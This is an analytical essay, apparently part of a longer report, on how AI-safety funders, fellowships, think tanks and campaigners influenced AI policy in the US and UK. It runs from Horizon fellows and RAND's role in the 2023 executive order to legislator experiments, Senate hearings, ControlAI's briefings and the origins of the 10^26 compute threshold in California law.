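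### How Horizon places its fellows

That route began with Open Philanthropy's own Technology Policy Fellowship, which covered AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy chose the first 15 fellows and placed them in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had briefly worked for OpenAI as a contractor, directed the project and then turned it into a separate non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy gave almost $3 million for the 2022 class, and Good Ventures gave Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023.

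Zwetsloot described the process in a 2023 interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* Fellows first spend about ten weeks in part-time training on how policy works and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to possible hosts and are placed if both sides agree. Horizon pays each fellow for one or two years, and some spend the first year in a think tank and the second in Congress. Most earned $105,000 a year in 2023, far less than an AI company would have paid them. At that rate, $1 million pays nine fellows for a year, so a tiny fraction of Coefficient's billion could put advisers in several important offices.

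*Politico* drew public attention to the arrangement in October 2023, when it reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were helping Senator Chuck Schumer lead the Senate's work on AI, each had one of these fellows. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI developers, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for two committees that draft AI rules (Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows non-profits to pay such salaries.

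Many of *Politico*'s sources called this a conflict of interest. They complained that the funder had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that its interest in long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would constrain those companies now. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, later put the first complaint more strongly, saying that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". That misdescribes Horizon, because the salaries came mainly from a philanthropy whose donors had invested in the industry. But a judge who owned shares in a party to a case would have to step aside, and it is reasonable to ask why an adviser paid by a shareholder should not at least disclose it.

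Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology, and rejects donors who want particular policy outcomes. The host decides what a fellow works on. Zwetsloot's examples included auditing AI tools for fairness and running a free COVID testing programme, neither of which has much to do with extinction risk. A person close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism, and some have published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments.

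These replies answer the charge that Horizon tells fellows what to say. They don't settle whether the fellows as a group favour one side, because an organisation can accept people of every viewpoint and still attract applicants mainly from one network. A survey comparing applicants' opinions with those of other technically trained people would settle it.

Horizon's other defence is that Congress lacks technical staff. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and less than 1% of new AI PhDs go into government, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable evaluation for donors. Senator Ted Cruz has said that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI. Congress does need technical staff, but that need makes the conflict of interest more serious, because an office with only one expert can't easily tell when that expert is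 wrong.

### Fellows whose salaries come from technology companies

In December 2023 *Politico* described a second group of fellows. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has sent scientists to work in Congress since 1973, had set up a "rapid response" group of six AI fellows with substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. The fellows worked for Senators Heinrich, Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly, and for the Senate Banking Committee.

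The financial interest is more direct here because Congress was considering rules for the companies that helped pay the fellows, whereas Open Philanthropy sold no AI products. AAAS can make the same defence as Horizon, that the scientists serve their hosts and that Congress needs them. Anyone who accepts this defence from only one of the two organisations should explain the difference.

Two of the senators, Heinrich and Rounds, had fellows from both programmes. If either had then sponsored a bill, critics of effective altruism could have attributed it to the Horizon fellow, and critics of the technology companies could have attributed it to the AAAS fellow on equally good evidence. The overlap also suggests that fellows go to offices already interested in AI. Schumer had chosen Heinrich and Rounds to help lead on the subject, which gave them a reason to want experts and made their offices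 attractive to those experts.

Outside money had reached the executive branch in the same way. *Politico* reported in December 2022 that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google with many AI investments, was helping fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration, partly through the Federation of American Scientists.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that has advised the US government since the 1940s, is the best-documented case of influence by a think tank with this funding. Before Jason Matheny became its chief executive, he founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019, mainly with Open Philanthropy's money, and then worked in the Biden White House. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity.

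That October, days before President Biden signed his order on AI, Matheny told staff that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action". The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes this remark. *Politico*, which had obtained a recording, reported in December 2023 that Matheny also said the National Security Council and two departments had been worried about catastrophic risk and had asked RAND for the work.

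His remark is much better evidence than a list of grants, since he was in a position to know and spoke privately. But a chief executive talking to his own staff has a reason to stress their importance, and "informed" could mean anything from supplying a footnote to writing a full draft. If officials were already worried and asked for the analyses, RAND did not alert them to the danger, though it could still have determined which remedy they chose. That is close to what Haas expected of epistemic communities. Open Philanthropy's part is harder to establish, because RAND might have done similar work with government money.

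The same people and organisations recur in this network. Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board, two of Horizon's senior staff had worked at the centre he founded, and RAND takes Horizon fellows. An aide who hears the same estimate from Horizon, RAND and the centre has therefore not heard three independent opinions.

Advice adopted through an executive order can take effect within months, but the next president can quickly revoke the order, as President Trump did with Biden's on his first day back in office in January 2025.

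### The advisers around the British summit

In Britain the advisers held official posts. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak's government appointed Ian Hogarth to chair a £100 million AI taskforce that helped prepare the Bletchley summit. Hogarth, a technology investor with a stake in Anthropic, had published an essay in the *Financial Times* that April against a race to "God-like AI". He agreed to sell his holdings in companies building such systems. The taskforce's advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who ran an alignment research non-profit. The taskforce's first partners included the Center for AI Safety, which had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, and the evaluation group that later became METR.

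In September 2023 *Politico* reported that people with ties to effective altruism were shaping Sunak's plans. The timing limits how much influence they could have had. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, 11 days before the government announced Hogarth's appointment, so the idea for it didn't come from Hogarth's taskforce. Matt Clifford, an investor who became one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, had been advising the government since the spring and could have influenced the plans earlier.

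The taskforce may have had more effect on the summit's agenda. The summit focused on the most capable AI systems and their catastrophic risks, and more than 100 trade unions, charities and other groups complained in an open letter that it neglected jobs and discrimination. The advisers may have caused this narrow focus, but it also suited Sunak, who wanted the heads of the leading labs to attend and wanted Britain to lead on something the European Union was not already regulating.

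### The fellowships up to 2026

Horizon kept growing after the criticism. By late 2025 it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and others in the White House, the Defense and Commerce departments, and think tanks as different as RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation. This makes it hard to describe the programme as an arm of either party. The fellows could still share a view on AI, because both parties contain people who worry about the technology or about China's use of it.

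Other organisations now run similar programmes. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes three-month research placements in Washington with a centre that studies AI governance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) introduces the federation's AI safety fellows, who are to turn "ambitious ideas into actionable policy".

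By September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", and critics called the attack a distraction from the public's growing concern (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). The attacks give Republican offices a reason to avoid fellows with this funding. An office could hire its own expert instead. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican interested in AI safety, is recruiting an AI fellow to his personal staff for the Congress that begins in January 2027, and Irwin reports that others may follow him.

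### What think tanks and their readers cite

Citations are one measure of which research reaches policymakers. Alexander Furnas and co-authors examined the scientific papers cited by congressional committees and by think tanks aligned with each party, over a period that ended before ChatGPT's release. They found that only 5% of the papers were cited by both sides, according to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). The figure covers all subjects, and it overstates the divide because a paper cited in only one document can't count as shared. Even so, it implies that a think tank close to one party is a poor way to get a finding to the other. A funder who wants laws to survive an election therefore has a reason to pay for research at Heritage as well as at Brookings.

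Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments that companies, universities, advocacy groups and others had sent to US agencies in response to 40 possible AI rules or requests for information, and used language models to extract and classify the sources cited in them. About half of the research cited was in preprints, and every type of commenter cited preprints. Officials have to judge this work without the help of peer review, and many agencies have nobody who can do that.

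Commenters of every kind also cited themselves, and a small group of organisations made more than half of all self-citations. When a think tank cites its own report in a comment, the number of sources goes up without any new evidence.

A citation shows that someone used a document, but they may have used it only to support a decision already made. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. It found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love's explanation is that agencies cite comments partly to defend themselves in court.

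### What a list of placements can show about influence

A good record of placements names the fellow, the payer and the office, and gives the dates. These details are enough to establish access and a possible conflict of interest. The dates also let a researcher rule out some claims.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had a Horizon fellow in his office before he introduced the GAIN AI Act in 2025. The bill would have made chipmakers offer their best AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and some other countries. Banks had been a hawk on China for years, so the fellow can't have given him that position, but might have suggested this remedy or drafted the text. The case looks suspicious because many effective altruists favour limits on chip exports, and Banks's office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Only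 emails, drafts or interviews could show what the fellow contributed. The Senate included the measure in its annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final law.

Comparing offices would be more informative than studying one at a time. Zwetsloot has said that fellowship programmes are too small to meet the demand from hosts, so some offices presumably wanted a fellow and did not get one. They would make a better comparison than offices that never asked, because they were interested in AI too. The difficulty is the small number of offices. Suppose that 60% of 15 offices with fellows sponsored an AI bill, and 40% of 15 similar offices without them. The standard error of the difference would be

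√(0.6 × 0.4 / 15 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 15) ≈ 0.18

or 18 percentage points. A gap of 20 points, which would be a large effect in politics, could therefore easily be chance. Researchers would need several more years of placements, or a finer measure than bills, such as the questions that members ask in hearings.

The programmes' own success rates are weak evidence of their effect on careers. Founders Pledge reports that every fellow who had finished the Horizon programme stayed in policy or public service, and the fellows it interviewed said Horizon had affected their decision to enter the field. But people who accept a pay cut to work in government probably wanted such a career already, and Founders Pledge concedes that it is too early to judge the programme's effect on careers.

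Placement records also miss some influence. Many fellows later get permanent jobs in the offices that hosted them or elsewhere in government. The public then pays their salaries, so lists of outside-funded staff no longer include them, although they may have more say over legislation than they did as fellows.

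## What makes legislators take up a claim about AI

Legislators hear about AI from their advisers, and also through emails, hearings, and half-hour meetings that campaigners request. Political scientists have tested such emails in an experiment and studied the hearings, and a British campaign group has published figures on its own meetings.

### An experiment with 7,300 emails

The best evidence on how legislators respond to a message about AI comes from an experiment in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023). In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six versions, chosen at random. Some told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial-recognition error. Others offered expert information with fact sheets, and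 the controls only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each of these three kinds of email had one version about AI's ethical implications and another about economic and international competition.

The Schiffs then recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar on AI policy. Emails with expert information drew 28% more engagement than the control emails, and emails with stories drew 34% more. The ethical frame did as well as the competition frame among legislators of both parties.

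The percentages are relative to the control group, so we can't tell from them how many offices took an interest. If 50 in every 1,000 control offices had engaged, for example, the figures would be 64 per 1,000 with expert information and 67 with a story. The control emails also gave people less reason to click, since a think tank's home page is less interesting than a story about a wrongful arrest. The experiment is therefore good evidence that legislators' offices prefer reading about AI to reading about a think tank. It doesn't show that stories work better than facts, and the Schiffs don't claim that it does.

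A click is weak evidence of how a legislator will vote, because an aide may have clicked on the legislator's behalf, and a legislator who reads a story may disagree with it. Schiff and Schiff appear to have simplified their own findings in a summary for a London School of Economics blog. They wrote that narratives were "at least as persuasive as expert information", although they had measured interest, not persuasion, and they gave the effect of stories as 30% instead of 34%.

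Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more, and so did legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI. The first result suggests that free information may not help the legislatures that lack it, because an office can't use an email it has no staff to read. The second fits Haas's expectation that experts have the most influence where officials are regulating something for the first time.

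The experiment took place about a year before ChatGPT's release, when an email about AI was more of a novelty. The examples the Schiffs describe are about wrongful arrest and rivalry with China, not extinction, so legislators might respond more or less to a warning about superintelligence.

Research on other subjects gives some idea of what would happen with stronger messages or stronger measures of their effect. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials in which researchers sent lawmakers fact sheets about substance use, with or without a personal story, but only to lawmakers who had already championed the issue. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes an experiment in a Southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met about 75 legislators,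 briefing each one on four bills picked at random, so that he could compare each legislator's positions on those four with their positions on the other 12. Nobody seems to have run an experiment like this on AI bills, though it would be much more informative than counting clicks.

### Does Congress follow the public on AI?

Legislators may also take up a subject because the public is talking about it. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) looked for this in Twitter posts from January 2017 to December 2019. He collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He used keyword lists to identify three frames: innovation, ethics and competition with other countries. Members of Congress showed little interest in AI at the time. Only 1,477 of their roughly 1.1 million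 tweets were about it, and fewer than half of the members ever mentioned it.

One of his methods was vector autoregression, which tests whether the past of one series helps to predict another. In simplified form, the equation for Congress is:

Congress this week = *a* + *b* × (Congress in the past two weeks) + *c* × (public in the past two weeks) + *d* × (newspaper in the past two weeks) + error

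The public and the newspaper have similar equations, and all three are estimated together. The term with *b* accounts for the tendency of members who tweeted about AI last week to do so again. If *c* is reliably above zero, the public's tweets add information that Congress's own past doesn't contain. Schiff then used the fitted equations to estimate the effect of a sudden jump in public tweets. Congress tweeted more about AI afterwards, but a jump in congressional tweets did not have a similar effect on the public. The public's tweets accounted for about 9–10% of the variation in congressional attention.

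Schiff also used a simpler method that compares tweets in the same week. This table shows how much congressional tweets in each frame changed when public tweets in that frame rose by one standard deviation, a fairly large but not unusual increase.

| Frame | Extra congressional tweets per week | Increase over Schiff's baseline | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | 1.49 | 22% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 20% | 0.015 |
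| Ethics | 0.26 | 13% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 4% | 0.733 |

The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if there were no relationship. The 22% may be too high because it uses a baseline of 6.66 congressional tweets a week. The 1,477 tweets over 156 weeks average about 9.5 a week, which would make the increase 16%.

Schiff concludes that the public influenced Congress only when it discussed AI's economic side, which is a stronger claim than his results support. The effect for innovation is statistically significant at the 0.05 level and the effect for ethics isn't, but the two differ by only 0.20 tweets a week. If the two estimates are independent, the p-values imply a standard error of about 0.26 for that difference, so we can't tell from the data whether Congress responded more to one frame than to the other. The result for competition is clearer, because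 the estimate is close to zero.

Even a reliable prediction doesn't prove causation. Suppose a company unveils an impressive robot on a Monday. Enthusiasts tweet about it that afternoon, and a congressman's press office tweets about it the following week. The public's tweets would predict the congressman's even if he never saw them. Schiff warns against reading his results as causal, but he argues that a hidden common cause is less likely when the relationship runs mainly in one direction. The robot example would also produce a one-way pattern, because press offices are slower than enthusiasts.

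The "public" in this study is also unrepresentative, since people who use the hashtag #AI are probably younger, more educated and more often male than voters. About 19% of their tweets used the innovation frame, and only 5% used the ethics frame. Over the three years, the share of Congress's AI tweets that used the ethics frame grew from almost none to about half, but the public's interest in ethics hardly rose. Members of Congress must have picked up the subject somewhere else, perhaps from academics and advocacy groups or from the *Times*, where it was common throughout.

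### How AI bills won or lost Republican votes in three states

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) asked why early AI bills often had support from both parties, and what ended that support. As a follow-up to the email experiment, they sent a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2%. The respondents resembled other legislators in sex and experience, but more of them were Republicans (65%, against 54% of all state legislators), and none were from California or Texas. People who answer a survey about AI are presumably more interested in it than their colleagues.

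Most respondents in both parties thought AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern (76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans). This is weak evidence that the parties agreed, because with only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the real gap could easily be 20 points instead of six. The disagreements were large enough to trust. For example, 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans preferred formal government regulation to softer forms of oversight. Republicans also ranked private companies much higher among the groups to listen to, but on ethical questions both parties ranked academics second out of seven groups.

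Jacobson and her colleagues then studied laws from Idaho, Illinois and Colorado, using votes, speeches and testimony. The Idaho case best shows how a claim about AI changes while legislators consider it.

In 2019 Greg Chaney, a Republican representative, sponsored an Idaho bill on pretrial risk assessment software, which estimates how safely a court can release a defendant before trial. The bill originally required evidence that the software was free of bias. Its supporters warned about racial discrimination, but some of Chaney's colleagues denied that there was any. A defence lawyer objected that the existing bail system was the real injustice, and called bias in algorithms "a theoretical potential problem". Chaney and his allies then stopped stressing race and argued that nobody could see how the software reached its scores. Legislators removed the bias requirement, kept a requirement to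 open the software to public inspection, and passed the bill unanimously.

Jeff Clayton, who helped draft and amend the bill and testified for it, runs the trade association of bail insurance companies. Its members lose business when courts release defendants without bail, which the software helps courts do. Critics of a technology can therefore have a financial interest in restricting it, and businesses sometimes support regulation. Clayton's interest doesn't make the complaint about secret software wrong, and a civil-liberties group also testified about the state's use of algorithms. Its witness described a lawsuit over computer-assisted Medicaid decisions in Idaho, which interested some legislators who had opposed the bill.

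Illinois legislators of both parties voted in 2019 to make employers tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some of those employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity, and a small group of Republicans voted against it. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote after insurance associations testified on one side and civil-rights and consumer groups on the other. In 2022, a stricter Colorado bill on facial recognition, which covered schools as well as police, won some Republican votes. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses opposed it.

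Jacobson and colleagues call the strategy behind such successes "subsystem shopping". A policy subsystem consists of the officials, lobbies and established arguments around one area of policy, such as insurance or policing. AI affects many of these areas, so a policy entrepreneur can choose which one to attach a bill to and avoid those where the parties have already taken sides. On this account, facial recognition legislation won Republican votes partly because its sponsors combined policing with education.

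That explanation is plausible, but the two Colorado bills differed in too many ways to test it. The second had academic witnesses and a divided police lobby, and it restricted government instead of private business, a kind of restriction Republicans often find easier to support. The sponsors may have included schools only because schools were buying the technology. The researchers studied only bills that became law, so they can't say how often the same strategy failed.

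The cases still suggest that, when warned of catastrophe, legislators from both parties can agree that a new technology is dangerous in some unfamiliar way. That agreement tends to break down when somebody specifies who would be harmed or proposes a costly remedy. Jacobson and colleagues call this "pseudo-consensus", and they think the period of easy cooperation on AI is ending as companies organise their lobbying and each party settles on a position. A study of real votes on state AI bills, *Investigating the politics and content of US state artificial intelligence legislation*, found that states did less on AI when unemployment and inflation were rising.

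### What senators repeated in the 2023–2024 hearings

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) sorted statements from six hearings on the oversight of AI into themes. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held the hearings, which ran about 15 hours in all. She found that senators and industry witnesses shared three beliefs: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must lead.

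The technology industry was the largest group among the witnesses, but not an overwhelming majority. Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and puts the industry's share at ten of 16, but her method section and appendix both give 21 witnesses. Only eight of them (38%) are listed in the appendix solely as people from technology companies. Adding Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, whom she lists under both academia and industry, would make ten, but Bengio had signed the 2023 pause letter and is hardly a spokesman for the companies. Three more witnesses with careers in the industry appeared in the last hearing, which was about insiders' criticisms.

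Leach's most interesting finding is that senators dropped the caveats from witnesses' claims. At the first hearing, in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company's tools might "one day" help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, said that "there are enormously productive uses" and gave curing cancer as an example, without Altman's "one day". Leach's other example is less convincing because Senator Dick Durbin kept much of the uncertainty. When he listed things he had heard about AI, he spoke of its "positive potential" and said that drug companies "could" use it.

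Both examples concern AI's benefits, but the same thing can happen to warnings. Senator Sanders's staff, for example, described 300 million jobs as lost when Goldman Sachs had called them exposed. Senators have a few minutes to make a point, and qualifications take time and weaken the point, whichever side it helps. Leach quotes selected examples but doesn't count how often senators kept the qualifications, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

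Leach also argues that senators took these ideas from the industry, but some of the testimony she cites came after senators had voiced similar ideas, so it can't have been their source. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said at the third hearing that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", a metaphor Senator Cory Booker had used at the first. Senator Chris Coons also warned about Chinese AI at the first hearing, but Leach's clearest industry statement against the Chinese approach comes from the fifth. She attributes a remark by Dally about keeping America's lead to the first hearing, although her own appendix shows that he testified only at the third. The senators could have heard these arguments from companies in private, where Leach suggests firms have other advantages, or read them in a newspaper.

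The hearings also show that a legislator can hear a warning without changing position. Bengio and Stuart Russell, another signatory of the pause letter, testified at the second hearing. Blumenthal mentioned the experts who wanted a pause and said, "I don't think it's going to happen". He compared AI development to a gold rush with too few law enforcers. He had accepted the danger and the need for rules but rejected the signatories' main proposal. Russell told the senators that human-level AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, which he called a "huge magnet" pulling everyone forward. Some listeners may take that estimate as a reason to develop AI faster, even though it was part of a warning.

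### ControlAI's meetings with British parliamentarians

ControlAI, the British non-profit that pays online creators to spread its message, also began asking legislators for meetings in the autumn of 2024, mostly by writing to people it didn't know. García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians by mid-May 2025. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 first briefings, 126 with parliamentarians in person and 14 with staff only. Of the parliamentarians, 42% were from the House of Commons, 35% from the House of Lords and 22% from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

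At these meetings ControlAI asks people to sign a public statement. Its theory is that many politicians privately worry about superintelligence but won't speak first, and that each signature makes it safer for the next person to sign. By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed after more than 160 meetings, according to an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. ControlAI's British subscribers also sent more than 10,000 emails, but these won perhaps only five to ten of the signatures.

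A public signature is better evidence of support than a click, because voters and party leaders can see it. But the high success rate applies to legislators who agreed to a meeting, and those who thought the subject absurd probably declined. Some signatories must have been worried about AI already, and the totals don't separate them from those who changed their minds. The 93 signatories at Westminster were also split almost equally between the two houses, so only about 46 were MPs, or 7% of the 650 in the Commons.

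The *Campaign Statement* that the parliamentarians signed says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. A Labour MP could sign that without going beyond the party's 2024 manifesto. ControlAI wants a prohibition on superintelligence, and the LessWrong version of *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers* says that more parliamentarians now speak openly in favour of one. But signing the statement does not show that any of the 125 would vote for a ban. In July, when the campaign had more than 125 supporters, Fortune (2026) described it as one for government recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, a description that leaves out the call for regulation.

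ControlAI could measure its own influence better than most groups can. It can't meet every member of both houses at once, so it could put them in random order and invite the first half this year and the second half next year. If the first half, including those who turned down a meeting, asked more parliamentary questions about superintelligence this year than the second half, the invitations would be the likely reason.

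The campaign has had some visible results in Parliament, though it is hard to say how much ControlAI contributed to them. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. ControlAI also had lawyers draft a full bill, which it presented to the prime minister's office. A cross-party group in the Commons later tabled an amendment that would create binding powers over catastrophic AI risk, the first of its kind in Britain according to the Effective Altruism Forum analysis. The Commons had not yet considered it when the analysis appeared. Amendments that MPs table without the government's support rarely pass.

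## How a policy proposal travels from a research paper into law

Most proposals never come to a vote, and ControlAI's amendment may not either. Two ideas from AI safety researchers, the compute threshold and the safety framework, did become law, and dated documents record their progress. A compute threshold determines which models or companies a rule covers. In a safety framework, a company explains how it will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds any.

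### Where the number 10<sup>26</sup> came from

The amount of calculation needed to train a language model is roughly:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with a trillion parameters (10<sup>12</sup>) on 16.7 trillion tokens (1.67 × 10<sup>13</sup>) therefore takes about 10<sup>26</sup> operations. With a tenth of the tokens, it would take about 10<sup>25</sup>.

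More compute has generally produced more capable models, and a company knows before training starts roughly how much it will use. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute a "very imperfect proxy for risk", and *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that smaller models trained on less data can also be state of the art.

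The number 10<sup>26</sup> appeared in July 2023 in an appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The paper proposed safety standards, registration and reporting for the most capable models, with licences as one way to enforce the standards. It offered 10<sup>26</sup> operations only as an example of a trigger, and made no definite recommendation for the threshold. It estimated that this much compute would cost nearly $100 million or more, so small and academic developers would be exempt. Because better algorithms get more out of the same compute every year, it also suggested a threshold that falls over time.

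Eight of the 24 authors listed an AI company or its research lab among their affiliations: four OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere's lab. Others worked at universities, think tanks and a law firm. So people from companies that the rules would cover helped write an early blueprint for those rules, though the paper says that authorship did not imply endorsement by their employers. The authors warned that rules based on private-sector expertise could favour industry.

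### RAND's testimony and the 2023 order

On 19 September 2023, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked at the White House, gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations, published as *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). He suggested that anyone using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model should have to protect it from theft. He also wanted independent assessments of such models, similar to the government's review of rocket launches, and said that unsafe models could be held back until developers fixed the problems.

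President Biden signed his executive order 41 days later. The text in the Federal Register (2023) uses the same number but requires much less. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their security measures and the results of their own safety tests. The order did not require independent checks of those results or give any official the power to block a model. It added a lower trigger of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological data, and the department was to replace both numbers with its own definitions.

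The matching number is limited evidence of influence, because two groups could have picked it independently. Alstott described 10<sup>26</sup> as several times more than any existing system had used, which made it the next power of ten. The legal basis is a more distinctive match. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial supplies. Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had told senators in April 2023 to use that law to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models.

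Senator Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, went further in a letter to Matheny, writing that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations. He also cited *Politico*'s report that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, particularly of section 4, which contains the threshold. RAND's spokesman had said that it provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz was attacking the order as a plan for censorship, and "all six" is an exaggeration, because the order replaced the recommended independent assessment with self-reporting. But the reported drafts and Matheny's own remarks to his staff are strong evidence that RAND helped write section 4, though it is only an inference that RAND took the threshold number from the July paper.

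According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), no known model had been trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations by February 2025, the month after President Trump revoked the order. The threshold may therefore never have covered a finished model, although companies also had to report plans to train a model above it.

In December 2023, weeks after Biden's order, the European Union's negotiators settled on a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> for the AI Act and attached heavier duties, including model evaluations. They may have borrowed the method from Washington or from the same researchers, but we can't tell which from the timing alone. The tenfold difference between the two thresholds greatly changes how many models each one covers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that about 30 public models exceeded 10<sup>25</sup> in April 2025 and only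 two exceeded 10<sup>26</sup>. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165 models above the European threshold and 81 above the American one, so a fixed threshold that covers very few models at first can cover dozens a few years later.

### What California kept after the veto

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, shows clearer signs of copying. The bill defined a large computing cluster as machines "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100" gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. Biden's earlier order has the same unusual phrase and both numbers.

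SB 1047 covered models that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and also cost over $100 million in computing power. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) stressed that the cost test would spare startups. The test would also raise the threshold as chips got cheaper. If the price of compute halved, a developer could use twice as many operations before the law applied. Anderljung and colleagues had instead suggested a threshold that falls as algorithms improve.

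The bill would have imposed heavier duties on developers than Biden's order did. Before training a model, they would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The committee's version required audits from 2028, but the California Legislature changed the date to 2026 in the final bill. One of the three sponsors was the campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 extinction statement.

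The committee opened its analysis with a long quotation from an open letter by current and former employees of AI companies, who warned of risks as severe as human extinction. This is unusually direct evidence that a public warning reached legislators. The letter gave the bill's supporters an argument, but it can't have prompted the bill, which Wiener had introduced four months before the letter came out in June.

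Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. He also criticised the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models. He then convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025.

A year after the veto, he signed Wiener's SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> and applies its main duties to even fewer developers, so his objection to covering only large models evidently wasn't decisive. The new law dropped the shutdown requirement, the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and the new state agency.

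The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) names the experts' report as the source of SB 53's approach and says which of the committee's amendments came from it. This explicit attribution is better evidence of influence than a resemblance between the texts. The report explains what the bill contained in July, but not why there was a bill, since SB 53 was introduced in January and passed the Senate in May, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Two of the bill's three sponsors had also sponsored SB 1047. In Kingdon's terms, Wiener and these groups were policy entrepreneurs who had a proposal ready when the governor asked for one.

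The multiple streams framework explains the threshold itself less well. It predicts an advantage for solutions that exist before an issue gets attention, but Anderljung and colleagues published their proposal about seven months after ChatGPT's release. The framework also does little to explain why some clauses survive and others don't.

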